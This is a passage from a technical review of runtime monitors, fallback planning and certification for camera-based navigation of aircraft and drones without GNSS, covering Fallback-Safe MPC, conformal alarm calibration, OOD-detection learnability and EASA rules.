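Here $x$ is the aircraft's true state, such as its position and velocity, and $g(x)$ is what the remaining sensors measure. The recovery policy $\pi_R$ turns those measurements into a control command, $w$ is a disturbance such as wind from a known range $\mathcal{W}$, and $f$ gives the next state. If the aircraft starts inside the set and follows the policy, it stays inside for any disturbance in $\mathcal{W}$.

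For a drone, being on the ground with its motors off in an empty field is a recovery set. Hovering between two buildings is not one if the drone can measure only its height and orientation, because a steady wind could push it into a wall.

Whether a recovery set is safe depends on which hazards the designer included. An aircraft stopped on a runway obeys a rule to stay on it but breaks a rule to keep it clear for landings. An aeroplane flying above all terrain avoids the ground only until its fuel runs out, so strictly it has no recovery set in the air, though it may have one for the length of a flight.

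### Fallback-Safe MPC step by step

A recovery set is useful only if the aircraft can reach it after the alarm. Sinha and colleagues ensure this by restricting the flight before any alarm. Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then replans.

Designers first choose how large a camera error the controller must tolerate. If $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate at time $t$ and $x_t$ the true state, the estimate counts as reliable when

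$$x_t - \hat{x}_t \in \mathcal{E},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of permitted errors. A larger set makes the aircraft fly more cautiously, because it must allow for larger errors at all times. A smaller set makes alarms more frequent.

At every step the computer then makes two plans. The nominal plan pursues the mission using the camera. The fallback plan uses only the remaining sensors and must end in the recovery set within $T+1$ steps. Let $\mathcal{R}_k$ contain every state the aircraft could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given any permitted estimation error and disturbance. The computer requires

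$$\mathcal{R}_k \subseteq \mathcal{X} \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, T, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all safe states. Both plans must also begin with the same command. The aircraft can therefore carry out that command and, if the next image triggers an alarm, continue with the rest of the fallback plan.

Suppose an aircraft flies at 50 m/s up a valley that ends in a wall 300 m above it. Climbing over the wall at 5 m/s takes 60 seconds, during which the aircraft covers 3 km. A tailwind of up to 10 m/s could add 600 m, and the permitted position error another 100 m. The aircraft therefore has to start climbing or turn back once the wall is 3.7 km away, even if the camera is working perfectly. A controller without a fallback plan would fly on until the aircraft could no longer do either safely.

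After an alarm, the aircraft follows the fallback plan from the previous step and switches to the recovery policy once it reaches the recovery set. Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays safe if a fallback plan existed at the start and every estimate before the alarm was reliable. This guarantee requires the monitor to raise the alarm no later than the first unreliable estimate. A detector that gathers evidence over 18 frames may be too late, because the latest fallback plans would already start from wrong positions.

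### The end-to-end guarantee

Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with the conformal method of Luo and colleagues, which calibrates on recorded failures. Successive frames are not independent, so the calibration uses only one anomaly score from each run, taken when the estimate first leaves $\mathcal{E}$. These scores are independent if the runs are. The monitor misses a failure only if it raises no alarm at any step up to and including the one where the estimate first leaves $\mathcal{E}$. The probability of this is at most the probability that it raises no alarm at that last step, so one score per run is enough.

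With $n$ recorded failures, the probability that the whole run is safe satisfies

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{n+1} - \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

The designer chooses $\delta$, the tolerated risk. The term $1/(n+1)$ lowers the guarantee because there are only $n$ examples of failure. With 33 examples, this term is 2.9%, so choosing $\delta = 5\%$ gives at least 92.1% safety if the last term is zero.

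The last term, the total variation distance, compares the distribution of first failures in calibration, $P$, with the distribution in service, $P'$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If 10% of first failures in service had a new cause, such as volcanic ash on the lens, and looked entirely different from those recorded in calibration, the distance would be 0.1 and the guarantee would fall from 92.1% to 82.1%. If all first failures in service were new in this way, the distance would be 1 and there would be no guarantee.

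Nobody can measure this distance in advance, because that would require a sample of failures the aircraft has not yet encountered. Sinha and colleagues note that it has no tight bound without further assumptions. The distance is zero if two requirements are met. First, the environment in service must have the same distribution as in calibration. Second, the same controller must fly the calibration runs, with a supervisor that knows the true error and triggers the fallback at the first bad estimate. Unforeseen conditions violate the first requirement, and they are the main reason for having an OOD monitor.

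The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes the camera estimate fails in every run. If the estimate fails in only a third of runs, the bound falls to a third of 7.9%, or 2.6%.

The proof also assumes that the fallback sensors have no error. That is reasonable for a wheel sensor that measures taxiing speed, but the velocity from inertial sensors drifts. The guarantee would apply to a long flight without GNSS only if designers included that drift in the model.

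### The simulated drones and the taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first tested the planning on a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane, with a monitor that detected failures perfectly. Vision normally located the drone to within 5 cm in each direction. After a failure, the position estimate was random, but the drone still measured its orientation and velocity exactly.

In one simulation, a drone's vision failed 1.5 seconds into a landing attempt. The recovery set was everything above a certain height, where the drone could climb away into open space. A controller with a fallback plan aborted the landing, while one that assumed vision would always work crashed the drone.

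In the other simulation the drone had to cross a road, and the recovery set was the ground on either side. The controller slowed the drone until it found a fallback plan that reached the far side, and only then let it cross. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, the drone came down on the road. Both controllers had the same perfect monitor, so the difference came only from planning the fallback in advance. However, these drones planned only 1.5 seconds ahead. An aircraft that needs a minute to climb out of a valley has to plan much further ahead, and the set of states it might be in grows with every step.

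The taxiing tests used the flight simulator X-Plane. Sinha and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. In an example with 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates worsened immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in every run.

In the full test, a third of the runs included rain, snow, darkness, blur or noise, which began after 13 to 19 seconds and reached full strength 5 seconds later. The permitted errors were 7° in heading and 1.3 m in distance, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centreline. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, but the guarantee holds for any score.

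Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every setting. The alarm almost never went off in runs without a camera failure, even when it was permitted to miss only 5% of failures. When the permitted miss rate was 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have ended in an accident.

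These are good results from little calibration data. But the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, so the distance term was zero by design and the test did not cover unforeseen conditions. About 33 of the 100 calibration runs had bad weather, so they could supply at most about 33 weather failures. At that rate, collecting the 999 failures needed for a miss rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. An aircraft in flight also has no fallback as simple as braking.

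### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

Sinha and colleagues chose each recovery set by hand, which works for a known runway but not for a drone over an unfamiliar city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that uses large AI models to find places to land and anticipate what could make those places unsafe. These models are slow, so FORTRESS runs them during normal flight and stores the answers.

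A vision model marks possible landing places, such as flat roofs, in about 6 seconds. A language model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or nearby people, in 4 to 16 seconds. Another model converts each danger, and the objects near each location, into vectors that are close together when their meanings are similar. The system treats a location as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all descriptions of known safe scenes are. After an alarm, this comparison takes 0.011 seconds and planning a route takes about 1.3 seconds, and a drone flying at 10 m/s covers about 13 m in that time.

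On descriptions from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones. One slow reasoning model, asked about each scene directly, recognised all the unsafe scenes but flagged 30% of the safe ones. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, ranged from 66% to 90% depending on which model compared the meanings.

The main limitation of FORTRESS for GNSS-denied flight is that it still needs usable camera images and an accurate position estimate. Its descriptions come from cameras and object detectors, and in the drone tests a motion-capture system supplied the position. It can avoid a burning roof that the cameras show clearly. If the alarm means that the position estimate is wrong, the drone cannot reliably find the roofs on its list of safe ones.

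### Comparing the fallbacks

The choice of fallback depends on what information the aircraft still has. The coasting times in the table assume the 0.1 milli-g accelerometer from the earlier examples, and each is the time until three standard deviations of drift fill the available space.

| Fallback | What it needs to know | How long it lasts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting on inertial sensors | Position and velocity at the last good fix | Just under 3 minutes with 40 m to spare, just under 10 with 500 m | Drifting into terrain or closed airspace |
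| Climbing | Height, orientation, airspeed, highest terrain within reach | Until fuel or battery runs low | Cloud or other traffic |
| Turning back to mapped terrain | Route since the last good fix, room to turn | As long as coasting does | Drift grows on the way back |
| Aborting a landing | Height, orientation, airspeed, a clear path upwards | Until the aircraft reaches a safe height | Alarm too close to the ground |
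| Landing at once | Height above ground, what lies below | Permanently, once down safely | People, traffic, water |
| Handing over to a pilot | An independent view or instruments, and a radio link if the pilot is remote | As long as the pilot can navigate | Late takeover or a jammed link |

Climbing requires the least horizontal accuracy, because the aircraft only has to clear the highest ground anywhere it might be. It also widens the camera's view, which may bring a recognisable river or road into the picture. But the aircraft may climb above the heights in the network's training data, and cloud can hide the ground.

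Turning back is attractive because it returns the aircraft to an area where the camera worked. But after five minutes on inertial navigation alone, the aircraft needs about five more to get back, which roughly quadruples its inertial uncertainty. The growth is smaller if the error comes from an accelerometer bias fixed to the airframe, because that error partly cancels after the turn. At 50 m/s and 30° of bank, a half turn is also almost 900 m wide, which is too wide for many valleys.

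An abort has to start early enough to stop the descent before the aircraft reaches the ground. An aircraft that descends at 3.5 m/s and pulls up with an upward acceleration of 1 m/s² loses about 6 m before it starts to climb, and a one-second delay in the alarm adds another 3.5 m. With that delay, an aircraft that is below about 10 m when the alarm should have sounded will touch the ground despite the abort.

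A remote pilot may be unavailable when the aircraft most needs one, because whoever jams GNSS can also jam the control link. A pilot on board doesn't need that link, but may see no more than the camera does in fog. If a pilot needs 10 seconds to take over, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels 700 m in that time, so it still needs an automatic fallback until the pilot has control.

The right choice can also depend on why vision failed, which the aircraft may not know. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) simulated small drones that lost their camera images either for 8 seconds or for as long as they stayed in a dark zone 1.35 m long. The two cases look identical at first. The table shows how many flights with the same basic flight controller completed their route with an accurate position.

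| Response | 8-second blackout | Dark zone |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on schedule | 70 of 96 | 69 of 96 |
| Hover and wait | 93 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Brake, back up, then decide | 92 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| The same, with a stored map | 93 of 96 | 85 of 96 |

Hovering works if the problem is temporary, but not if the location causes it. The combined method backs the drone up about half a metre along its route. If usable images return, the location is treated as dark and the drone crosses it without vision. If they don't, the drone waits 6 seconds before flying on.

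Going back also helped the drone recover an accurate position. In all cases, inertial drift grew to about 8 cm after 4 seconds and 25 to 30 cm after 7. When the drone regained sight of surfaces it had already tracked, only 2 to 8% of that error remained. When it came out on the far side of the dark zone, where the surfaces were new to it, much more of the error often remained.

These drones flew at about 0.2 m/s around a circle with a radius of 1 m, and the simulated camera delivered either good images or none. An aircraft whose network is confidently wrong gets no such clear sign of failure. An aeroplane could circle instead of hovering and turn round instead of backing up, but each manoeuvre would take far longer, and drift would grow accordingly.

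### When to trust vision again

Fallback-Safe MPC does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, even if the camera is usable again. That suits an aircraft that has stopped on a runway, but not one that loses its estimate for a few seconds over a lake. ASTM's standard lets the monitor return control to the complex function once that function behaves acceptably. Nagarajan and colleagues warn of chattering, in which the system switches back and forth rapidly because a value hovers around the threshold.

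One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the score has to fall well below the alarm level before the system accepts vision again. Another is to ignore brief disturbances. He et al. tolerate an implausible heading for up to 2 seconds, and suggest an alarm if a heading error above 10° fails to fall to 8° within about 10 seconds. However, at 5 m/s, a constant error of 10° takes the aircraft almost 9 m sideways during a 10-second wait. That is within the 12 m limit used by He et al. but beyond the 6 m limit used by Sinha et al.

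Each time the aircraft returns to vision, the monitor could also miss a new failure. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee covers only the first failure in each run. If an aircraft returned to vision ten times, a new failure followed each return, and the monitor had an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it would have a 40% chance of missing at least one.

Zhang and Jiao use several rules to make the return safer. After images come back, the drone waits for three more accepted updates before trusting them. If it had stopped, it must also fly slowly and steadily for half a second before rejoining its route over at least 3 seconds. If the estimate jumps by more than 30 cm, the drone brakes and settles first. After 12 seconds without vision, it abandons the route. The manoeuvre delayed the flights by about 9 to 14 seconds.

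Three updates at 20 frames per second span only 0.15 seconds, so they can confirm that the camera is working but not that a map match is in the right field. Checking matches from places far apart against the measured motion, as described earlier, is a better test, especially after long coasting has widened the innovation gate.

Even a correct match to a stored map can make the position estimate worse if the camera images were missing only briefly. Zhang and Jiao replayed real drone recordings and removed the images for set periods. After 1 second without images, correcting the position from the map raised the average error from 9.2 to 16.0 cm, because the map's alignment error was larger than the drift. After 4 seconds, the correction reduced the error from 19.6 to 17.3 cm.

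## What theory and testing can establish before flight

Designers can argue that an aircraft is safe even though its network sometimes fails. The argument requires that the network rarely makes a hazardous error, that a monitor catches most of these errors, and that the aircraft has a safe fallback after an alarm. The remaining risk is then a product of small probabilities. These probabilities must apply to the errors that occur in flight, but before flight designers can measure them only on errors they have collected or created.

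### The argument in numbers

For one approach, let $e$ be the probability of a hazardous error and $m$ the probability that the monitor misses it. Let $a$ be the probability of a false alarm when there is no such error, and $b$ the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. The total risk is

$$R = e\,m + e(1-m)\,b + (1-e)\,a\,b.$$

Suppose the network makes a hazardous error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of these errors. If the fallback is perfect, $b$ is zero and only the first term remains, so 5 approaches in 100,000 have an undetected error. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses and false alarms occur on 3% of approaches, the false alarms add fallback failures on another 3 in 100,000. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more errors can then increase the total risk.

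The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines integrity for precision approaches in Annex 10 of its standards. Thys and colleagues trace the numerical limit back to a target of one lost aircraft in 100 million approaches. They count about ten incidents for every such accident, which allows one incident in 10 million approaches, and they assign half of that to integrity failures. Crews correct much of the wrong guidance they receive, so the calculation allows seven integrity failures for each incident, or 3.5 in 10 million approaches for the whole navigation system. The 2 in 10 million mentioned earlier is the share for on-board monitoring.

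The example exceeds that limit by a factor of 250. With the same network, the monitor's miss rate would have to fall to

$$m \le \frac{2\times10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 0.0002.$$

The limit also depends on having a crew. If an uncrewed aircraft had to meet the same accident target and nobody could correct its guidance, the factor of seven would no longer apply, and the permitted miss rate would be about 0.00003.

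### How many failures a test needs

The calculation that gave 59 failures for a 5% miss rate gives a much larger number for 0.0002. With the same 95% confidence, a designer needs this many independent errors:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0002)} \approx 15{,}000.$$

The monitor has to catch all of them. If it misses one, the number rises to about 23,700.

At one error per 1,000 approaches, recording 15,000 errors takes 15 million approaches, or 71 years of continuous flying at the 150 seconds per approach that Thys and colleagues assume. Splitting the argument into premises does not by itself shorten the test, because showing directly that the rate of undetected errors is below 2 in 10 million would also take about 15 million approaches, with no undetected errors in any of them. Measuring the network and the monitor separately saves time only if engineers can produce errors faster than flight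 does, for example in a simulator.

Airlines could collect real errors by running the camera system in the background on ordinary flights and comparing it with GNSS. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying four approaches a day, would need about ten years to collect enough errors. EASA expects in-service data to feed a continuous safety assessment, so the estimates could improve after approval. But retraining the network can change both its errors and the monitor's miss rate, so the earlier data may no longer apply. The errors also have to be independent, and 5,000 errors at one runway with confusing markings would not be.

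The network's own error rate is easier to establish. About 3,000 independent approaches without a hazardous error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. Combining this with a separate 95% result for the monitor guarantees only 90% confidence that both are true.

### Whether the catch rate holds in flight

The miss rate is an average over different kinds of error. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the hazardous errors and the monitor misses a share $m_k$ of that kind, then

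$$m = \sum_k w_k\,m_k.$$

Suppose a geometric monitor catches all 15,000 errors in a test that covers fog, blur and misplaced corners. In flight, the network also sometimes confuses two matching parallel runways, which leaves no residual for the monitor to detect. If this confusion causes one in 1,000 hazardous errors, the overall miss rate is at least 0.001, five times the limit. To meet the limit, errors that the monitor cannot detect must make up less than one in 5,000 hazardous errors, and a test that omits them cannot establish this.

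A test can also mislead if it contains the right kinds of error in the wrong situations. Suppose approaches differ in difficulty:

| | Ordinary approaches | Difficult approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all approaches | 99% | 1% |
| Network makes a hazardous error | 0.05% | 5.05% |
| Monitor misses an error | 2% | 50% |

The network still errs on one approach in 1,000 overall. If engineers insert artificial errors into recordings of randomly chosen approaches, they will measure a miss rate of about 2.5%. But half of the network's natural errors occur on the difficult approaches, so the monitor misses 26% of all natural errors. Undetected errors therefore occur on 26 in 100,000 approaches, about ten times the 2.5 in 100,000 estimated from the test.

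In general, if the error rate and the miss rate both depend on the conditions $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)\,m(x)] = \mathbb{E}[e(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[m(x)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(e(x), m(x)\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to be weak on the same inputs as the network. An OOD monitor is meant to make it negative by raising more alarms where training data are sparse. This works only if the monitor detects what is unfamiliar. If it uses the network's own features, it may miss the same details as the network. If it was trained on the same mislabelled images, it may fail to flag the resulting errors.

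Sharing a camera is a further problem that adding more cameras only partly solves. Thys and colleagues allow the camera equipment to fail on one approach in ten, because dirt and water droplets on the lens are common, and suggest using three cameras. If the cameras failed independently, all three would fail on one approach in 1,000. In rain that wets every lens, the rate could stay close to one in ten.

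The fallback can also fail from the same cause as the original system. The ICAO-based calculation allows guidance to stop at 2,000 times the permitted rate of incidents, because crews can often finish an approach by eye. That reasoning does not hold in fog that blocks the view of both the camera and the crew.

### What learning theory proves

A theorem could replace some of this testing if it showed that a detector trained on enough familiar images will recognise any unfamiliar one. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when such a theorem is possible.

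In their setting, the algorithm $A$ sees a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar images and no unfamiliar ones. It then has to handle a mixture of both. Let $R_D(h)$ be the average loss of a detector $h$ when $D$ describes the familiar images, the unfamiliar images and their proportions. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of such situations if, for every $D$ in the collection,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

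Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of detectors the algorithm can choose from. The same $\epsilon(n)$ must hold across the whole collection, so the algorithm must handle every kind of unfamiliar image the collection allows.

Fang and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no detector trained only on familiar images can approach the lowest possible error rate in every possible situation. The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a single number describes the haze in an image, and familiar images are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. An image between 0.5 and 1 could be either. If a share $\alpha$ of the images in flight is unfamiliar, accepting images in this range as familiar gives an error rate of $\alpha/2$, while rejecting them gives $(1-\alpha)/2$. The better choice depends on $\alpha$, which cannot be estimated from familiar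 training images, however many there are.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which applies even when familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. It assumes that the detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ have limited flexibility, meaning a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. It also assumes that, for any given image, some detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can reject it, and that there is no upper limit on how many different images a detector can accept. Limited flexibility normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but there the training data include examples of every class.

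The last assumption does not hold for digital images, because only finitely many exist. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, OOD detection is learnable when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This is little help in practice, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per channel can take about $10^{362{,}500}$ different values, and learnability does not imply that a practical number of training images is enough.

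More useful exceptions limit which situations can arise. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar images, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each distribution, a single detector must come close to the best possible result both on the familiar images and on every kind of unfamiliar image that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

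Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the necessary number of training images depend on the situation. Absence of overlap is still not enough, because infinitely many situations are consistent with any finite training set. They then worked out which further assumptions help:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable eventually? | With a sample size known in advance? |
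|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar images | Yes | Yes, if familiar images lie in a region of limited size |
| A smooth probability density for either group | Yes | Yes, if familiar images lie in a region of limited size |
| Familiar images fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and familiar images have a probability density | Yes | No |

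If every unfamiliar image is more than $\tau$ away from every familiar one, the detector can simply accept new images that lie within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training images fill the familiar region. But if familiar images vary in ten independent ways, each over a range of $10\tau$, covering them all takes at least $5^{10}$, or about 10 million, training images.

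For an aircraft, the assumption of a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is weak. Fog and dusk set in gradually, so the two kinds of image can be arbitrarily close, even though a frozen desert may look very different from the farmland in the training data. Designers would have to justify the gap from knowledge of the flight conditions, since they cannot prove it from the training images.

These theorems concern guarantees over whole collections of situations, so they do not show that a particular monitor will fail in fog. A monitor may still work well in the conditions an aircraft meets. Changing the measure of success to AUROC does not avoid the problem, since *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for that measure.

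### Deliberately deceptive images

An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered to make a network fail, often while the network reports high confidence. The alteration can be physical, such as markings painted on the ground. Ferreira and colleagues think such images are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, and want designers to use monitors built specifically for adversarial inputs.

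Failure statistics do not apply to this threat because an adversary does not choose images at random. A monitor might miss 0.02% of random errors, as in the earlier example, but an adversary with a copy of the system could test many deceptive patterns in private. If each pattern had an independent 0.02% chance of getting past the monitor, 15,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The adversary could then use that pattern repeatedly, and the monitor might miss it almost every time.

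An adversary can also exploit a monitor that works correctly. Torens and colleagues note that repeated false detections of people on landing sites could keep an air taxi from landing. If this happened at several sites at once, the aircraft might run out of alternative sites.

Painted markings cannot alter an inertial sensor, so comparing the camera with other sensors remains useful while the other sensors' drift is small. But whoever deceives the camera may also jam GNSS, which removes the best independent check. Trials in which specialists try to deceive the system can reveal weaknesses, but trials that find none do not establish a miss rate against a different or more patient adversary.

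### What EASA asks of monitors

According to EASA, engineers do not assign a failure probability to conventional aviation software. They follow a strict development process to limit mistakes and use probabilities only for hardware. EASA's 2024 guidance treats learned components differently. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, applicants should use the network's measured performance to estimate conservatively how often each type of failure occurs. EASA also wants them to allow for the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and acknowledges that connecting such probabilities with safety analysis is difficult.

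The guidance treats ODD monitoring and OOD detection as separate requirements. According to the objectives that Torens and colleagues quote, a system should be able to check that its inputs are within the specified limits for range and distribution, and that its outputs meet their performance limits and the required level of confidence. The crew needs to learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act. If these measures leave too much risk, the applicant has to add further protection, and a safety assessment has to examine whether the protections are independent.

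EASA expects systems to handle inputs outside the ODD through some combination of detecting them, continuing to perform the intended function and keeping the aircraft safe in another way. It recognises that ODD limits are much harder to monitor for images than for simple sensor readings, and names an OOD discriminator as one technique to consider. None of these objectives sets a minimum detection rate.

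Aviation software and hardware have a development assurance level, from A for the most critical to E for the least. EASA will not initially accept learned components that contain items at level A or B, and it does not allow the level to be reduced within a learned component. The same restriction would apply to a neural network used as a monitor, so the most critical functions have to rely on conventional components.

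The 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. It does not yet cover higher levels of automation, such as a drone that navigates by camera with little or no human involvement.

### Rules, proposals and standards in December 2026

Unlike EASA's guidance, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding. It has been in force since August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages, and aviation still needs its own rules to implement them. In June, the European Parliament (2026) adopted a resolution on a proposal to simplify how the AI rules take effect by amending both the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation.

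EASA published its own proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, on 10 November 2025. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the decision on them for 2027, so they remain a proposal in December 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. But EASA's (2026) summary of its AI work, prepared for a conference in September, lists only the first.

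On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. According to the announcement, it extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). This draft comes closest to covering a drone that navigates alone, but it is neither final nor binding.

In parallel, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing an industry standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) for the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a committee presentation, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a companion document of use cases expected in mid-2027. Once published, the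 standard could give applicants an agreed way to show compliance, but only to the extent that authorities accept it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked with these groups on the same questions. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA belongs to the group that helped develop EASA's proposal. The committee gave its 2025 presentation at an FAA meeting on machine learning. Torens and colleagues cite an FAA report on neural networks that guide small aircraft to a runway.

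Researchers disagree about how much new regulation is needed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* argues that existing standards, such as DO-178, the main one for aviation software, are insufficient because a network's behaviour comes from data rather than written requirements. Torens and colleagues cite an opposing argument that the existing framework is enough for most low-risk uses of machine learning. Even if that is right, it would not cover a camera that guides an aircraft to a runway without GNSS, where an undetected error can be catastrophic.

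These civil rules and limits do not generally apply to military aircraft, which armed forces approve under their own airworthiness rules. They may accept a much higher loss rate for a drone that carries nobody and flies over empty terrain. If the permitted rate is one undetected error in 1,000 flights, about 3,000 independent flights without such an error would give 95% confidence that the drone meets it. That figure covers only accidental errors, and a military drone is more likely than an airliner to meet an adversary who studies its camera system.
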